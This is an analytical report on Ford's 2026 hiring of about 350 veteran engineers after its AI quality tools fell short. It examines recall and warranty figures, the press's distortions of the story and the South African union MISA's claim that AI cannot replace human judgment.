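# Labor reactions to Ford's rehiring of veteran engineers, including MISA's case for human judgment

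## What Ford did and what its executives said

In June 2026 the Ford Motor Company said that over three years it had added about 350 experienced engineers and technical specialists, known inside the company as "gray beards", because its automated and artificial intelligence (AI) quality tools had not performed as it expected. The news came out in the same week that Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study, a yearly US survey in which the research firm JD Power counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days with a new car. In July the Motor Industry Staff Association (MISA), a South African trade union, cited the case as proof that AI cannot replace human judgment. How well the case supports that claim depends on which tools fell short, who the specialists were, what they do, and how much of Ford's improvement came from them.

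### The recall and warranty problem

A recall is a campaign to repair, free of charge, a safety defect in vehicles already on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, counts recalls. In 2023 Ford issued 56 recalls covering 5.7 million vehicles, more recalls than any other maker of passenger cars, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Warranty Annual Reports*. In 2025 it broke the industry's decade-old record for recalls in a single year, as Wehner and Genovese (2025) reported on 26 December in *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*. Ford ended the year with 153 recalls covering 12,958,128 vehicles, according to NHTSA figures cited by Kalmowitz (2026) in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*.

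Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, wrote that by mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. Using Ford's annual report, Warranty Week found that the company paid $4.78 billion in warranty claims during 2023, up 15% on the year before. That is almost certainly the same figure before rounding, and it covers all the repairs Ford paid for under warranty, including ordinary ones as well as recalls.

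Recalls do sit somewhere inside it. In its next annual accounts Ford opened the warranty reserve at the same $11.5 billion with which Warranty Week closed 2023, and Ford describes that reserve as covering both ordinary warranty repairs and "field service actions", its term for recalls and similar campaigns. The accounts do not split the two. The note, reproduced in edgar.tools' *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES*, gives these movements:

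| Warranty and recall reserve, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at start of year | 11,504 | 14,032 |
| Paid out during the year | −5,831 | −5,733 |
| Set aside for warranties issued that year | +6,294 | +6,707 |
| Added for warranties issued earlier | +2,690 | +2,266 |
| Currency and other | −625 | −82 |
| Balance at end of year | 14,032 | 17,190 |

When Ford sells a vehicle, it sets aside the expected cost of repairs. The fourth line shows how much Ford added because its earlier estimates were too low, which was almost $2.3 billion in 2025. The yearly payout had already risen about a fifth above the $4.8 billion that Fortune quoted.

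How Ford accounts for recalls matters for what its executives later said. In mid-2025 Ford told investors that a recall over fuel injectors would cost about $570 million and that it would treat the expense as a special item. Companies leave special items out of the "adjusted" profit that analysts usually discuss, so warranty costs can look lower in adjusted results than in actual cash spending.

### Cameras on the line, reviews before the line

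Ford does two quite different kinds of quality work that both appear in this story, and readers can easily run them together.

Ford told Rogelberg that its AI vision system uses off-the-shelf smartphones, mounted on the assembly line to photograph parts such as hose connections and electrical connectors as they are put together. Image-recognition software checks the pictures and alerts the operator if something looks wrong, and the operator corrects it before the component moves on. Ford said the system has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants worldwide, performing millions of inspections. Rosenholtz reports 900 cameras, perhaps an older count, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, an article on the car site Motor1.

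The specialists work much earlier, while a part is still a drawing. In its 25 June announcement, Ford (2026) says that they are free from daily production schedules and act as "internal auditors". Every week they run design reviews, mandatory for the teams concerned, to look for ways a part could fail. They also mentor junior engineers. Their remaining task is to rework the company's AI tools, which public accounts describe in little detail. *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, a Bloomberg report republished by SupplyChainBrain, says that they reprogram the tools to prevent glitches. Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, writes that they improve the data on which Ford trains the tools.

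A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. If a worker fails to clip a hose into place, a camera can catch the mistake. But if the designers routed the hose too close to something hot, a camera trained on correctly built cars won't flag it, because the hose runs there in every correctly built car. Only a person or tool that examines the design can find that fault, ideally before Ford has paid for the tooling.

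Neither Bloomberg's reporters nor Ford's announcement names any AI tool that fell short. The executives' remarks point mostly to tools used in design, and Ford has shown no sign of regretting the cameras. In the announcement, Bryce Currie, the chief manufacturing officer, lists AI vision systems among Ford's investments to support its operators.

### The statements of 24 and 25 June

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, spoke to reporters on a conference call on 24 June, the day before JD Power published its results. He called AI a fantastic tool but "only as good as the information you use to train it". He said Ford had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements" would produce a high-quality product, and had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers, who had seen many product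 cycles. His remedy was to have the most experienced people train the tools.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words or rules. Codified knowledge is written down as rules, specifications or documents, like the design requirements Ford gave its tools.

Poon used neither term in the remarks that Bloomberg quoted, but his account fits them well. Ford had supplied the codified part and found it insufficient. But he also proposed having veterans train the tools. If they can, then at least some of what they know can pass into software, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that it never could.

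Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said on the same call that Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. It then "brought back technical specialists" who search for failure points before a part reaches the plant. He put the veterans "at the heart" of the turnaround, but he also described problems that had little to do with AI. According to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, Galhotra said the software, hardware, manufacturing and supply chain teams had often worked in isolation, so they caught defects late and fixed them under pressure. He wanted to replace that "find-and-fix" habit with prevention.

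Accounts differ on why Ford had run short of veteran engineers. In Moore's account of Poon's remarks, many of them retired or left before anyone had built their knowledge into the AI systems. According to CBT News, Poon said that Ford let them go. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) found him vague on the point and added that Ford has shed roughly 5,300 salaried positions since its employment peak in 2020. In the remarks these outlets quote directly, neither Poon nor Galhotra admits that Ford fired engineers to replace them with AI, as some headlines claimed.

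Jim Farley, the chief executive, said on Bloomberg TV on 25 June that warranty and recall costs were falling, contributing to "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" in savings. He mentioned the vision systems but gave most of the credit to old-fashioned hard work and attention to small details. Farley has also predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

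### Who the 350 were

Ford rehired some of the 350 specialists, but nobody has published how many. The rehiring is the most quoted fact about the group.

Bloomberg reported that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, "many of them former employees and others from suppliers". Ford then said, in a statement to Motor1 that Rosenholtz added to his article on 2 July, that it had added more than 350 experienced specialists through "internal promotions or new talent". The statement does not mention former employees, unless "new talent" includes them, and engineers who were promoted into the posts had never left Ford. The Next Web combined the two versions and wrote that Ford had rehired, newly hired or promoted the 350. *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes them as "new or rehires". Neither article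 gives a number for each group.

Ford has also given different totals. Its announcement of 25 June gave the number as "roughly 300 veteran engineers", and Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* places those 300 in the vehicle engineering division. A few days later, a Ford spokesperson told Rogelberg "more than 350 experienced tech specialists". The figures could both be right if another 50 or so work in other divisions, but Ford has not explained the difference.

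Galhotra's "brought back" and Bloomberg's "many" make it very likely that a substantial number of the engineers had worked for Ford before, though the share could be a third or three quarters. The share matters for the labor argument because a company that takes back people it had let go is conceding something about its earlier decision. It concedes less if it promotes its own senior engineers or recruits from a supplier, since it may only have decided that design reviews needed more staff.

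### From tenth to first

Ford's survey result is solid. JD Power (2026) surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees of 2026 model-year vehicles, asked them 227 questions after 90 days of ownership, and combined the answers with dealers' repair records. The score is the number of problems per 100 vehicles, so lower is better. Ford scored 152, the best result among mass-market brands, followed by Nissan with 156 and Buick with 162. The mass-market average was 177. Only Porsche and Genesis, both premium brands, did better than Ford. Ford had ranked tenth among mass-market brands a year earlier and 15th or 16th in 2023 (Ford's announcement gives both).

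Ford improved by 41 problems per 100 vehicles over the year, which puts its 2025 score at 193. The industry went from 192 to 175 over the same year, its best yearly improvement since 1997. If Ford had only matched the industry, it would have improved by about 17 points. The remaining improvement of roughly 24 points is still very large for one year and needs an explanation specific to Ford.

The survey counts irritations as well as breakdowns as problems, and better cupholders were the biggest single contributor to the industry's gain in 2026. JD Power also gives awards to plants based only on defects and malfunctions, excluding design complaints. Plants run by Toyota, Hyundai and Porsche won the platinum and gold awards. Since the cameras are there to catch assembly defects, the plant awards are the one part of the published results that might show their effect. But the awards are a crude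 measure, because a Ford plant could have improved a great deal without winning one.

### What deserves the credit

Ford's announcement credits five changes, including the hiring of the veteran engineers. In 2023 the company put vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one organization led by Galhotra. It also brought suppliers into development earlier, gave plant operators AI vision systems and rebuilt its software testing. Ford says the earlier work with suppliers cut problems at the launch of new vehicles by 30% in a year. Over the same few years it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for an October 2025 investor call adds another change, a testing regimen for engines and transmissions that runs up to seven times longer than the old one.

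All of this overlapped, and Ford has not said how much each part contributed. Comparing vehicles the specialists reviewed with similar vehicles they did not review would help isolate their effect, but the announcement includes no such comparison.

Ford says its largest gain came in infotainment, the screens and phone connections, and that software improvements drove it. The rest of the industry got worse in that category. But the best-known veteran specialists work in vehicle engineering, and the executive who spoke for them runs hardware. For software, The Next Web describes a separate effort with a new 40-person quality team and more than 100,000 AI-powered automated tests. Automated testing may therefore have contributed more to the infotainment gain than the veterans did. There is a stronger case for crediting them with the significant improvement Ford also reports in the powertrain,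 though the longer tests may have contributed too.

Timing also limits how much the specialists could have contributed to the survey results. The survey covered 2026 models, and carmakers settle most of a vehicle's design years before it goes on sale. Specialists who joined in 2023 could have influenced those models much more than those who joined in 2025. The F-150, the Super Duty and the Mustang won their segments in 2026, but they had also won them in 2025, when the brand as a whole ranked tenth.

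The specialists may still have made a difference. Weekly reviews by people who have watched parts fail for thirty years sound like an excellent idea, and two senior executives chose to praise the specialists when they could have praised anything. Their praise is some evidence that the specialists helped, but it isn't enough to determine whether they account for twenty of the 24 points or two.

### Recalls and costs since the announcement

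Ford remained the most recalled carmaker in America during this time. Galhotra responded on 24 June that recalls are a "lagging indicator" because they mostly concern vehicles designed under the old system. He expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced the older ones, but would not give a date.

Ford's recalls did not fall much in the second half of 2026. By late June the company had issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. CarScoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year With A Driver's Seat* (2026) put the total at 61 recalls and 13,518,991 vehicles by 28 July, more than half of all the vehicles recalled in the country up to then. Kalmowitz put it at 75 recalls and 14,037,387 vehicles by 24 September. Ford was on course for far fewer recalls than in 2025, but the average recall was more than twice as large, so it had already passed that year's total of vehicles.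 At the start of December it recalled another 704,152. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* warns that carbon monoxide can leak into the cabins of certain Escape and Bronco Sport vehicles while they idle. Anderson (2026), in *Ford, In Yet Another Recall, Bringing Back 704,000 Vehicles*, reported a potential link to two deaths and said no repair was available yet.

Much of this supports Galhotra, since no design review held in 2025 could have prevented two of the recalls. The carbon monoxide recall covers the same 2020 to 2024 models that Ford recalled in the United States over fuel injectors in 2025. The other, in June, covers vehicles from 2012 to 2020 that Ford had to recall again after earlier fixes failed (Hughes, 2026, *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles*).

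The driver's seat defect in CarScoops's headline, however, is the kind that early supplier checks and mandatory reviews ought to catch, because it involved a new part from a new supplier. Ford recalled 79,579 Explorer and Lincoln Aviator vehicles because the seat could recline by itself, far enough to trap someone in the second row. Its engineers traced the fault to the recline motor, whose supplier was new in late 2025. Ford built the vehicles between 24 November 2025 and 27 June 2026, so the last was built two days after the survey results came out. Still, they make up about 0.6% of the 13.5 million, and one missed defect is weak evidence of how often defects are missed.

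Ford's accounts give mixed support to Farley's claim about savings. Cash warranty payments fell by less than 2% in 2025 and were $1.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 2.1% on a year earlier, according to OpenCapital's *Standard and Extended Product Warranty Accrual, Decrease for Payments*. Those payments mostly go to repair vehicles sold in earlier years, so they lag, as recalls do. The money Ford sets aside for new warranties should respond sooner. It fell by 18.7% over the same period, from $1.69 billion to $1.37 billion, according to OpenCapital's *Product Warranty Accrual Warranties Issued*. That is a saving of the size Farley described, but the amount set aside is Ford's own forecast of future repairs, and it also falls when Ford sells fewer vehicles.

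There is less evidence for the second half of the year. After Ford reported its third-quarter results in October, the Morningstar analyst Whiston (2026) wrote in *Ford Earnings* that the company was doing a good job on the material and warranty costs it can control, but gave no figure for warranty costs.

A proper test of the new system will take longer. Ford told investors in October 2025 that recalls peak when a vehicle is three to five years old, so recalls of the 2026 models that won the survey would peak between about 2028 and 2031.

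## How the press retold the story and what commentators concluded

Much of the coverage of Ford's 350 specialists drew on a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 about veteran engineers, many of them former employees, whom Ford had hired over three years. By the end of the next day, at least two outlets had reported that Ford had fired its engineers or replaced them with AI. No Ford executive is on record saying so, and the outlets that made the claim most plainly offered no evidence for it.

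### How engineers became inspectors

The confusion over whether Ford rehired inspectors or engineers began with Bloomberg's own headlines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry for this case, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), lists two Bloomberg headlines from 25 June, "Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors After AI Fell Short" and another that also used "Inspectors". The trade site that republished the article used "Engineers" instead, so Bloomberg probably corrected the word, but the article's web address still contains the old headline.

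Ford's specialists review designs, whereas an inspector checks parts or cars that workers have already made. Calling the specialists inspectors implies that they work on the assembly line, doing the same job as the cameras. A reader could then easily suppose, though Ford described no such thing, that Ford had replaced inspectors with cameras, found that the cameras missed defects, and given the inspectors their work back.

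News outlets still used the word "rehired". In Black Enterprise on 6 July, Hill (2026), in *AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion*, cited the BBC in reporting that Ford had rehired more than 300 "veteran engineers and quality inspectors". In the Daily Wire article *Iconic American Company Re-Hires Humans After AI Wasn't Up To Their Jobs*, Wilson wrote that Ford had rehired "veteran" quality inspectors and counted engineers from suppliers among them, though Ford can't have rehired people who had never worked there. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short*, from the Cypriot news outlet Politis, added a motive, describing the AI systems as "introduced to replace human inspection".

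*Ford re-hires fired engineers after AI fails to meet expectations*, published on 30 June 2026 by the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba, identified the system meant to replace people as the 900 cameras in Ford's plants. The site made this connection by placing a Ford executive's description of the cameras to investors next to Poon's remark that Ford had expected too much from feeding its design requirements to AI, although that remark was not about the cameras.

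The use of "rehired" changed in a similar way. The word is accurate for some of the 350 engineers, but by 26 June *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) was applying it to all of them. Three years of hiring were also reported as one event. On 29 June the betting site Polymarket posted on X, under the words "JUST IN", that Ford "rehires more than 300 veteran human engineers". The car site ClubAlfa called all 350 "resurrected pros", as if every one of them had left Ford and come back. The Mary Sue's *Ford Is Quietly Rehiring Hundreds of Veteran Engineers* suggested secrecy, although Ford's executives had described the hiring on a conference call with reporters.

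### How "left" became "fired"

The claim that Ford fired people for AI appeared on the story's first day, in a Gadget Review headline that the OECD monitor dates to 25 June: "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back". A day later, a headline on the technology site Neowin presented the claim as an admission by Ford's executives that they "made a mistake when they replaced human engineers with AI". Poon's actual admission, about misjudged tools and neglected expertise, was narrower.

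Three more versions followed:

- Al Bawaba wrote on 30 June that Ford had decided to "fire their top safety and quality engineers" because it thought AI could do the job. The site cited Bloomberg for the rehiring and nobody for the firing.
- On 1 July the Detroit television station Fox 2 published Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*. The summary has Ford hiring 300 engineers "after laying them off for AI", which makes the people hired and the people laid off the same 300. That can't be right for engineers who came from suppliers, or for those whom Ford promoted.
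- On 6 July Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, on the technology site BGR, gave Bloomberg as the source for the replacement.

Bradley's order of events also conflicts with the dates. He says Ford announced a broad move to AI in its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, the rush led to serious quality problems, and Ford hired the veterans in response. But Ford had been adding specialists since about 2023, and it issued more recalls than any other maker of passenger cars that year. Ford told investors on the call that the deployment had already begun, so some of it predated the call, but Bradley gives no date early enough to put it before the quality problems and the hiring.

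The best support for the story that Ford fired the veterans is CBT News's paraphrase of Poon, which says Ford let them go. "Let go" can mean that Ford dismissed them, or only that it did nothing to keep them. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* paraphrases him as saying that Ford had not preserved engineers' knowledge before many of them left. Even if he meant that Ford dismissed them, Poon was describing a loss that weakened the AI tools, and he did not say the tools were the reason for that loss.

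The claim still entered a reference source. The OECD entry opens with a summary, labeled as AI-generated, which states as fact that Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI-driven systems. The monitor sorted 11 articles about the case, labeling seven as reports of an "AI Incident", meaning that AI had caused harm, and four as background. It put Bloomberg's two headlines in different categories, though they almost certainly belong to one story. The Gadget Review entry also mentions fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, which are unrelated to how Ford checks its designs. The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

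Rosenholtz made a smaller error in Motor1, overstating the rehired engineers' achievements by writing that, according to Farley, they were contributing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to Ford's finances. In the fuller quotation in Rogelberg's Fortune article, Farley is talking about falling warranty and recall costs and does not mention the engineers.

Ford toned down its explanation while the press was making the story more dramatic. On 29 June Rogelberg quoted a spokesperson who said that AI is only as good as the people using it, and "that's why we have hired" more than 350 specialists. The statement Ford sent to Motor1, published on 2 July, is almost identical, but "that's why" has become "one reason why", and "hired" has become "added through internal promotions or new talent". The later version ties the hiring less closely to the limits of AI. Ford may simply have been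 correcting a loose first draft, or it may have wanted some distance from a week of headlines about firing and rehiring.

### Why Ford cut engineers in 2022 and 2023

Ford did dismiss many engineers shortly before or during the years in which it added the specialists. The firing story therefore has some basis in fact, but it lacks a link between the dismissals and AI.

In August 2022 Ford told employees it would cut 2,000 salaried workers and 1,000 contract workers, mostly in the United States and Canada. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting 3,000 white-collar jobs, many in Michigan* (2022), an Associated Press report, quotes the email from Farley and executive chairman Bill Ford explaining the cuts. They called Ford's cost structure "uncompetitive" and wanted to move resources toward electric and connected vehicles. They also wrote that they were "eliminating work" and simplifying functions,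 which could describe automation, but the report doesn't mention AI.

Farley was blunter about engineers the following February. In a radio interview quoted by Bove (2023) in *Ford's CEO is the new face of a more 'efficient' corporate America*, he said Ford needed 25% more engineers than its competitors to do the same work. He was comparing Ford with rival carmakers, not engineers with software. His example of waste was the electric Mustang Mach-E, which Ford had designed with 1.6 kilometers of unnecessary wiring, adding 70 pounds to each car. Farley cited this as a reason to simplify the company, but a good design review should also catch that sort of mistake.

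A week later, Ford announced 3,800 job cuts in Europe over three years, 2,800 of them in engineering (Padeanu, 2023, *Ford Confirms 3,800 Job Cuts In Europe By 2025 Amid EV Transformation*). Tim Slatter, who ran Ford's British business, said electric cars needed less development work because engineers could reuse the same technology across models (The Irish Times, 2023, *Ford to axe 3,800 European jobs in electric-car overhaul*).

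In June 2023 Ford cut several hundred more salaried jobs in North America, most of them in engineering. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) reported a cost disadvantage of $7 billion against competitors and Farley's view that much of the workforce lacked the skills for battery-powered cars. Only a month earlier he had said he did not foresee reductions among engineers. Just Auto, citing Reuters, reported that Ford connected the layoffs to its growth plan, called Ford+, and was leaving unprofitable locations. (The June article puts the 2022 cuts at 3,000 salaried workers plus 1,000 contractors. The lower figure, from the time of the announcement, is probably the right one.)

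AI may have caused these cuts, but that is a guess, because nobody has published a document, a former manager's account or even a count of dismissed engineers that would show it. Employers don't always give their real reasons for layoffs. In 2022 and 2023 investors wanted to hear about electric cars, and a manager who privately expected software to make up for departing engineers might not have said so. Poon's remarks are consistent with this, because a company that trusts its new tools will worry less about losing engineers.

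If Ford began adding specialists about three years before June 2026, it started at roughly the time it was cutting engineers in North America and Europe, which is also awkward for the company. The planned engineering cuts in Europe alone were eight times as large as the whole group of 350 specialists. Ford could have been cutting one kind of engineer while looking for another, and its spokesman T.R. Reid said in 2022 that companies commonly cut and hire at the same time. It could also have cut too deeply and then repaired some of the damage. In that case, Ford underestimated its own engineers, at least partly because it was optimistic about electric cars. A union could make good use of that argument, but it is about layoffs and only indirectly about AI.

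### What commentators concluded

Labor economists appear to have written little about the case. *At Ford, AI wasn't ready for prime time*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, comes closest, but it mostly quotes news coverage. Nearly all the interpretation came from journalists who cover cars, technology and business.

Commentators most often concluded that AI had failed. Angry Bear's title states this mildly, while Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars* (2026) describes humans coming back to fix what AI "broke". Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* credits experience "that no software can yet replace". The best support for this conclusion is Galhotra's admission that automated quality systems had disappointed Ford, which deserves weight because companies rarely say this about a technology they are still buying.

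Still, "broke" goes too far, because a tool that misses a design fault did not cause it. The timing also weakens the conclusion. If disappointing tools prompted the first hires, Ford was using those tools by about 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Boing Boing was right to include "yet". Brogang, writing for the Australian trade site GoAuto, also concluded that AI "cannot yet replace decades of accumulated engineering experience".

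Others blamed the managers. Quartz (2026) reported that Ford had misjudged what AI could deliver on its own. The newsletter *Man Bites Machine* (2026) was harsher. It focused on Poon's word "mistakenly" and pointed out that Ford admitted the mistake only after its numbers had started to improve. This explanation has the firmest support because it relies only on Poon's own admission, but it is also the most comfortable one for Ford. If the tools only lacked good training, then the money spent on them was not wasted and better training will fix the problem. Ford hasn't published the before-and-after results that would show whether better training has worked.

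Rogelberg concluded that people and AI do best together, which is also Ford's position. A company representative told her that AI is very important to the quality gains, "in tandem with deep technical expertise". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East took a similar view, describing Ford as "doubling down on AI" while it rehired veterans. The cameras are a decent example of the combination, because the software spots a loose connection and a worker fixes it.

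Rogelberg cited a contested 2025 MIT study as wider support. In it, only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return on their trials of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The study is weak support for Ford's case because public accounts do not show that the design tools that disappointed Ford were generative, and a low return on trials does not show whether adding experts would have raised it. The conclusion "together" would also fit almost any result. It does not specify how many experts a company needs or for how long, which is what an employee would want to know.

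Rosenholtz was much bleaker, writing that Ford had brought people back "temporarily to train their own replacements". Bradley more cautiously wrote that it was unclear what would happen to the engineers once the AI had absorbed their expertise. The Latino media outlet mitú wrote that the "kicker" was that a returning engineer would have to teach the AI meant to replace him.

Poon's statement that Ford needed "the most experienced individuals" to train its tools gives these writers reason to be suspicious. But Rosenholtz added the word "temporarily". In its statement to Motor1, Ford gives no end date and describes the specialists as working alongside newer colleagues and teaching them. Training AI is only one of their tasks, and Ford could still need people to run design reviews after the tools improve. Whether experts make themselves replaceable by training software depends on how much of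 their knowledge it can learn.

Ford's own statements have different implications for how long it will need its experts. On 24 June, Poon said AI was only as good as the information used to train it, which suggests Ford might need the experts less once they have supplied that information. Five days later, the spokesperson said AI is only as good as the people using it, which implies that Ford will always need them.

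### Farley's forecast about office work

Commentators who doubted Ford's good intentions often quoted its chief executive, Jim Farley. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025, Farley said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States. *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar* (Ma, 2025), a Fortune article of 5 July, made the prediction its headline. A year later, Rosenholtz placed it right after the savings credited to the specialists, and Boing Boing opened with it.

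Farley's remark makes Rosenholtz's suspicion more reasonable. A chief executive who expects half of office jobs to disappear will presumably look for some of those cuts in his own company, and engineers are office workers. But the remark does not show that Ford plans to replace these engineers. Farley was forecasting for the whole country, and by then Ford had already spent about two years adding specialists.

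It is also compatible with Ford's line about people and AI working together, since AI could take over routine engineering and leave a smaller number of veterans to check its work. The junior engineers whom the specialists are mentoring would then have the most to fear.

Farley was far more confident about people in factories. At the same festival, Fortune (2025) reported, he estimated that robots could do perhaps 10% of Ford's operations, or 20% with humanoid robots, but "it's not going to be 80%". His example was a worker in a German plant who used a bicycle tire, a wheel and a wooden slat to close a truck's tailgate stuck on the line. So in 2025 Farley saw human skill as irreplaceable on the factory floor but expected AI to take over much office work. However, the shortfall his executives described a year later was largely in engineering, which is office work.

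## What MISA said and how its argument works

MISA's *Ford’s AI setback proves human expertise is irreplaceable* came out in early July 2026, less than two weeks after Bloomberg reported on Ford's veteran engineers. The statement, about 300 words long, makes three arguments without separating them: that AI cannot do what experienced people do, that pushing experts aside will hurt employers, and that work has a dignity which technology must not take away. The Ford case supports the second argument fairly well and the first a little. It does not affect the third, which would stand even if Ford's AI had worked perfectly.

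### A union of dealerships and workshops

MISA mainly represents people who sell, service and repair cars, whereas Ford's 350 specialists help design them. The union began in 1929 as an organization for white-collar workers. It now describes itself as the largest trade union in South Africa's retail motor industry, which includes dealerships, repair workshops and fuel stations. In MISA's *Gratitude for increases amidst economic turmoil* (2025), the members who welcome a pay rise are a receptionist, a booking clerk and a tire fitter. The union had more than 72,000 members in August 2025 and now says it has over 79,000.

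MISA belongs to the Federation of Unions of South Africa (FEDUSA), a politically non-aligned group with more than 500,000 members. It negotiates pay in the Motor Industry Bargaining Council, which, according to MISA, covers about 303,000 employees and 18,500 employers. Some of those employers make components, so MISA's industry isn't purely retail. MISA calls itself the majority union on the council. Since its members are only about a quarter of the employees, this presumably means it represents most of those who belong to a union.

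MISA probably has few members, if any, at Ford's South African plants. When Ford announced in August 2025 that it planned to cut more than 470 jobs there, it sent formal notice to the union Solidarity "and others", Dludla (2025) reported in *Job losses hit major South African car manufacturer*. Business Report carried an angry response from the National Union of Metalworkers of South Africa (Numsa). MISA could have been one of the "others", but in its July statement it doesn't claim any of the 474 workers as members, and it would have had good reason to mention any it had.

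MISA's interests also differ somewhat from those of assembly workers. In January 2026 it warned the government against protecting car plants from Chinese and Indian imports at the expense of the dealers who sell those imports, according to Engineering News' *Don’t protect vehicle assembly sector to the detriment of the retail sector*. In August MISA (2026) asked the government to extend its plan for the car industry to retail. Martlé Keyter, the union's chief executive officer for operations, complained about "protecting only those who build cars", but also called growth in manufacturing and growth in retail complementary.

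Still, a retail union has good reason to follow what happened at Ford, because AI is already changing its members' work through automated diagnostics, predictive maintenance and online customer service. A mechanic who has spent thirty years tracing faults has a lot in common with the veteran engineers Ford rehired, though the comparison is harder to make for a booking clerk.

### Checking the facts

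MISA got the outline of the story right. Ford added more than 300 experienced people, and its chief operating officer said that automated quality systems had not produced the results the company wanted. MISA also did not repeat the false claim that Ford had fired engineers to make room for AI, which appeared in the headline of Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*.

The details are less reliable. MISA says that Ford "had to rehire more than 300" people. That number fits the whole group of specialists, but only some were former employees. MISA also leaves out that the hiring took three years, so readers could easily mistake it for a sudden reversal.

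Its phrase "quality inspectors and engineers" repeats a mistake that began with Bloomberg's first headlines. The specialists review designs and don't inspect finished parts.

MISA then says Ford had deployed "thousands" of AI-powered cameras. Ford told Rogelberg it had more than 1,000, so MISA's figure is too high by a factor of about two, if not more. MVPro Media's *From recall crisis to vision driven precision* gives a lower and apparently earlier count, with nearly 700 inspection points in North American plants for the smartphone cameras and a little over thirty for a second system that analyzes continuous video.

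The MVPro article also says Ford rolled out the smartphone cameras in early 2024, which is a problem for MISA's account. If Ford added the specialists over the three years before June 2026, it began around mid-2023, so it can't have added the first of them in response to the failure of those cameras. An older automated system may have disappointed Ford by then, and the cameras could have influenced later hiring, but Ford has never said that they did.

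According to MISA, the AI systems did not consistently detect "supply chain and quality issues". The supply chain claim probably goes back to October 2025, when Ford told investors that its cameras would help to "mitigate supply disruptions", as Tom's Guide reported. MISA uses very similar wording when it writes that Ford installed the cameras "to mitigate disruptions and catch defects". But Ford was describing what the cameras were for, and no executive says they did it badly in the remarks that the press has quoted.

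MISA also gives its own explanation of the failure, which is that the systems lacked "the contextual awareness and instinct honed by seasoned professionals". Poon, the Ford engineering executive, blamed the way the company had trained its tools. The two explanations overlap, but Poon's implies that better-trained tools would do better, a possibility MISA doesn't consider.

Keyter calls the rehiring "quiet", as earlier press reports had. Among them, Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* described Ford as "quietly rehiring" for three years. The word is defensible if it only means that few people outside Ford noticed the hiring until June 2026. But Ford then told reporters about it on a conference call, to explain a success. Calling the rehiring "quiet" also weakens Keyter's point that it amounts to an acknowledgment of how much people matter,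 because an open admission by senior executives is much better evidence of that than a hiring program Ford had tried to hide.

MISA also left out two important facts. The first is that Ford had just come first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study, for the first time since 2010. This was the best evidence MISA had for its claim that "when technology falls short, it is workers who restore resilience and ensure quality." The second is that part of the specialists' job is to improve the AI tools. Leaving this out helps MISA's case, because Ford was using the same expertise MISA cited as proof of what AI can't do to make its AI better.

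*Let down by AI* (Patel, 2026), published on 7 July in the South African newspaper The Citizen, made the claim even stronger. In its headline, Ford's "failure" proves "human judgment irreplaceable". MISA had written of a setback for AI, and its own headline was about human expertise. Ford does not appear to have replied to MISA in public.

### Three arguments in one quotation

The longest quotation from Keyter makes all three arguments in four sentences. It opens with a moral demand: "We must never allow technology to strip away the dignity of work." Keyter then makes the factual claim that AI can assist but cannot replace the human innovation and intervention behind progress. Finally, Keyter says that protecting workers safeguards "the future of our industry" as well as jobs, which is a prudential argument that appeals to the long-term good of the business.

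A press statement can reasonably give three reasons for one conclusion, since an employer who is unmoved by appeals to dignity may still care about warranty costs. But the reasons depend on different facts, and a reader who takes them as a single argument will think that Ford's experience supports all three equally.

### One company and the word "cannot"

MISA's factual claim is that AI "cannot replace" the judgment, tacit knowledge and lived experience that people bring to their work. That claim is much broader than Ford's experience, which is that some tools it has not named failed to deliver what it expected after it trained them in a way it now regrets.

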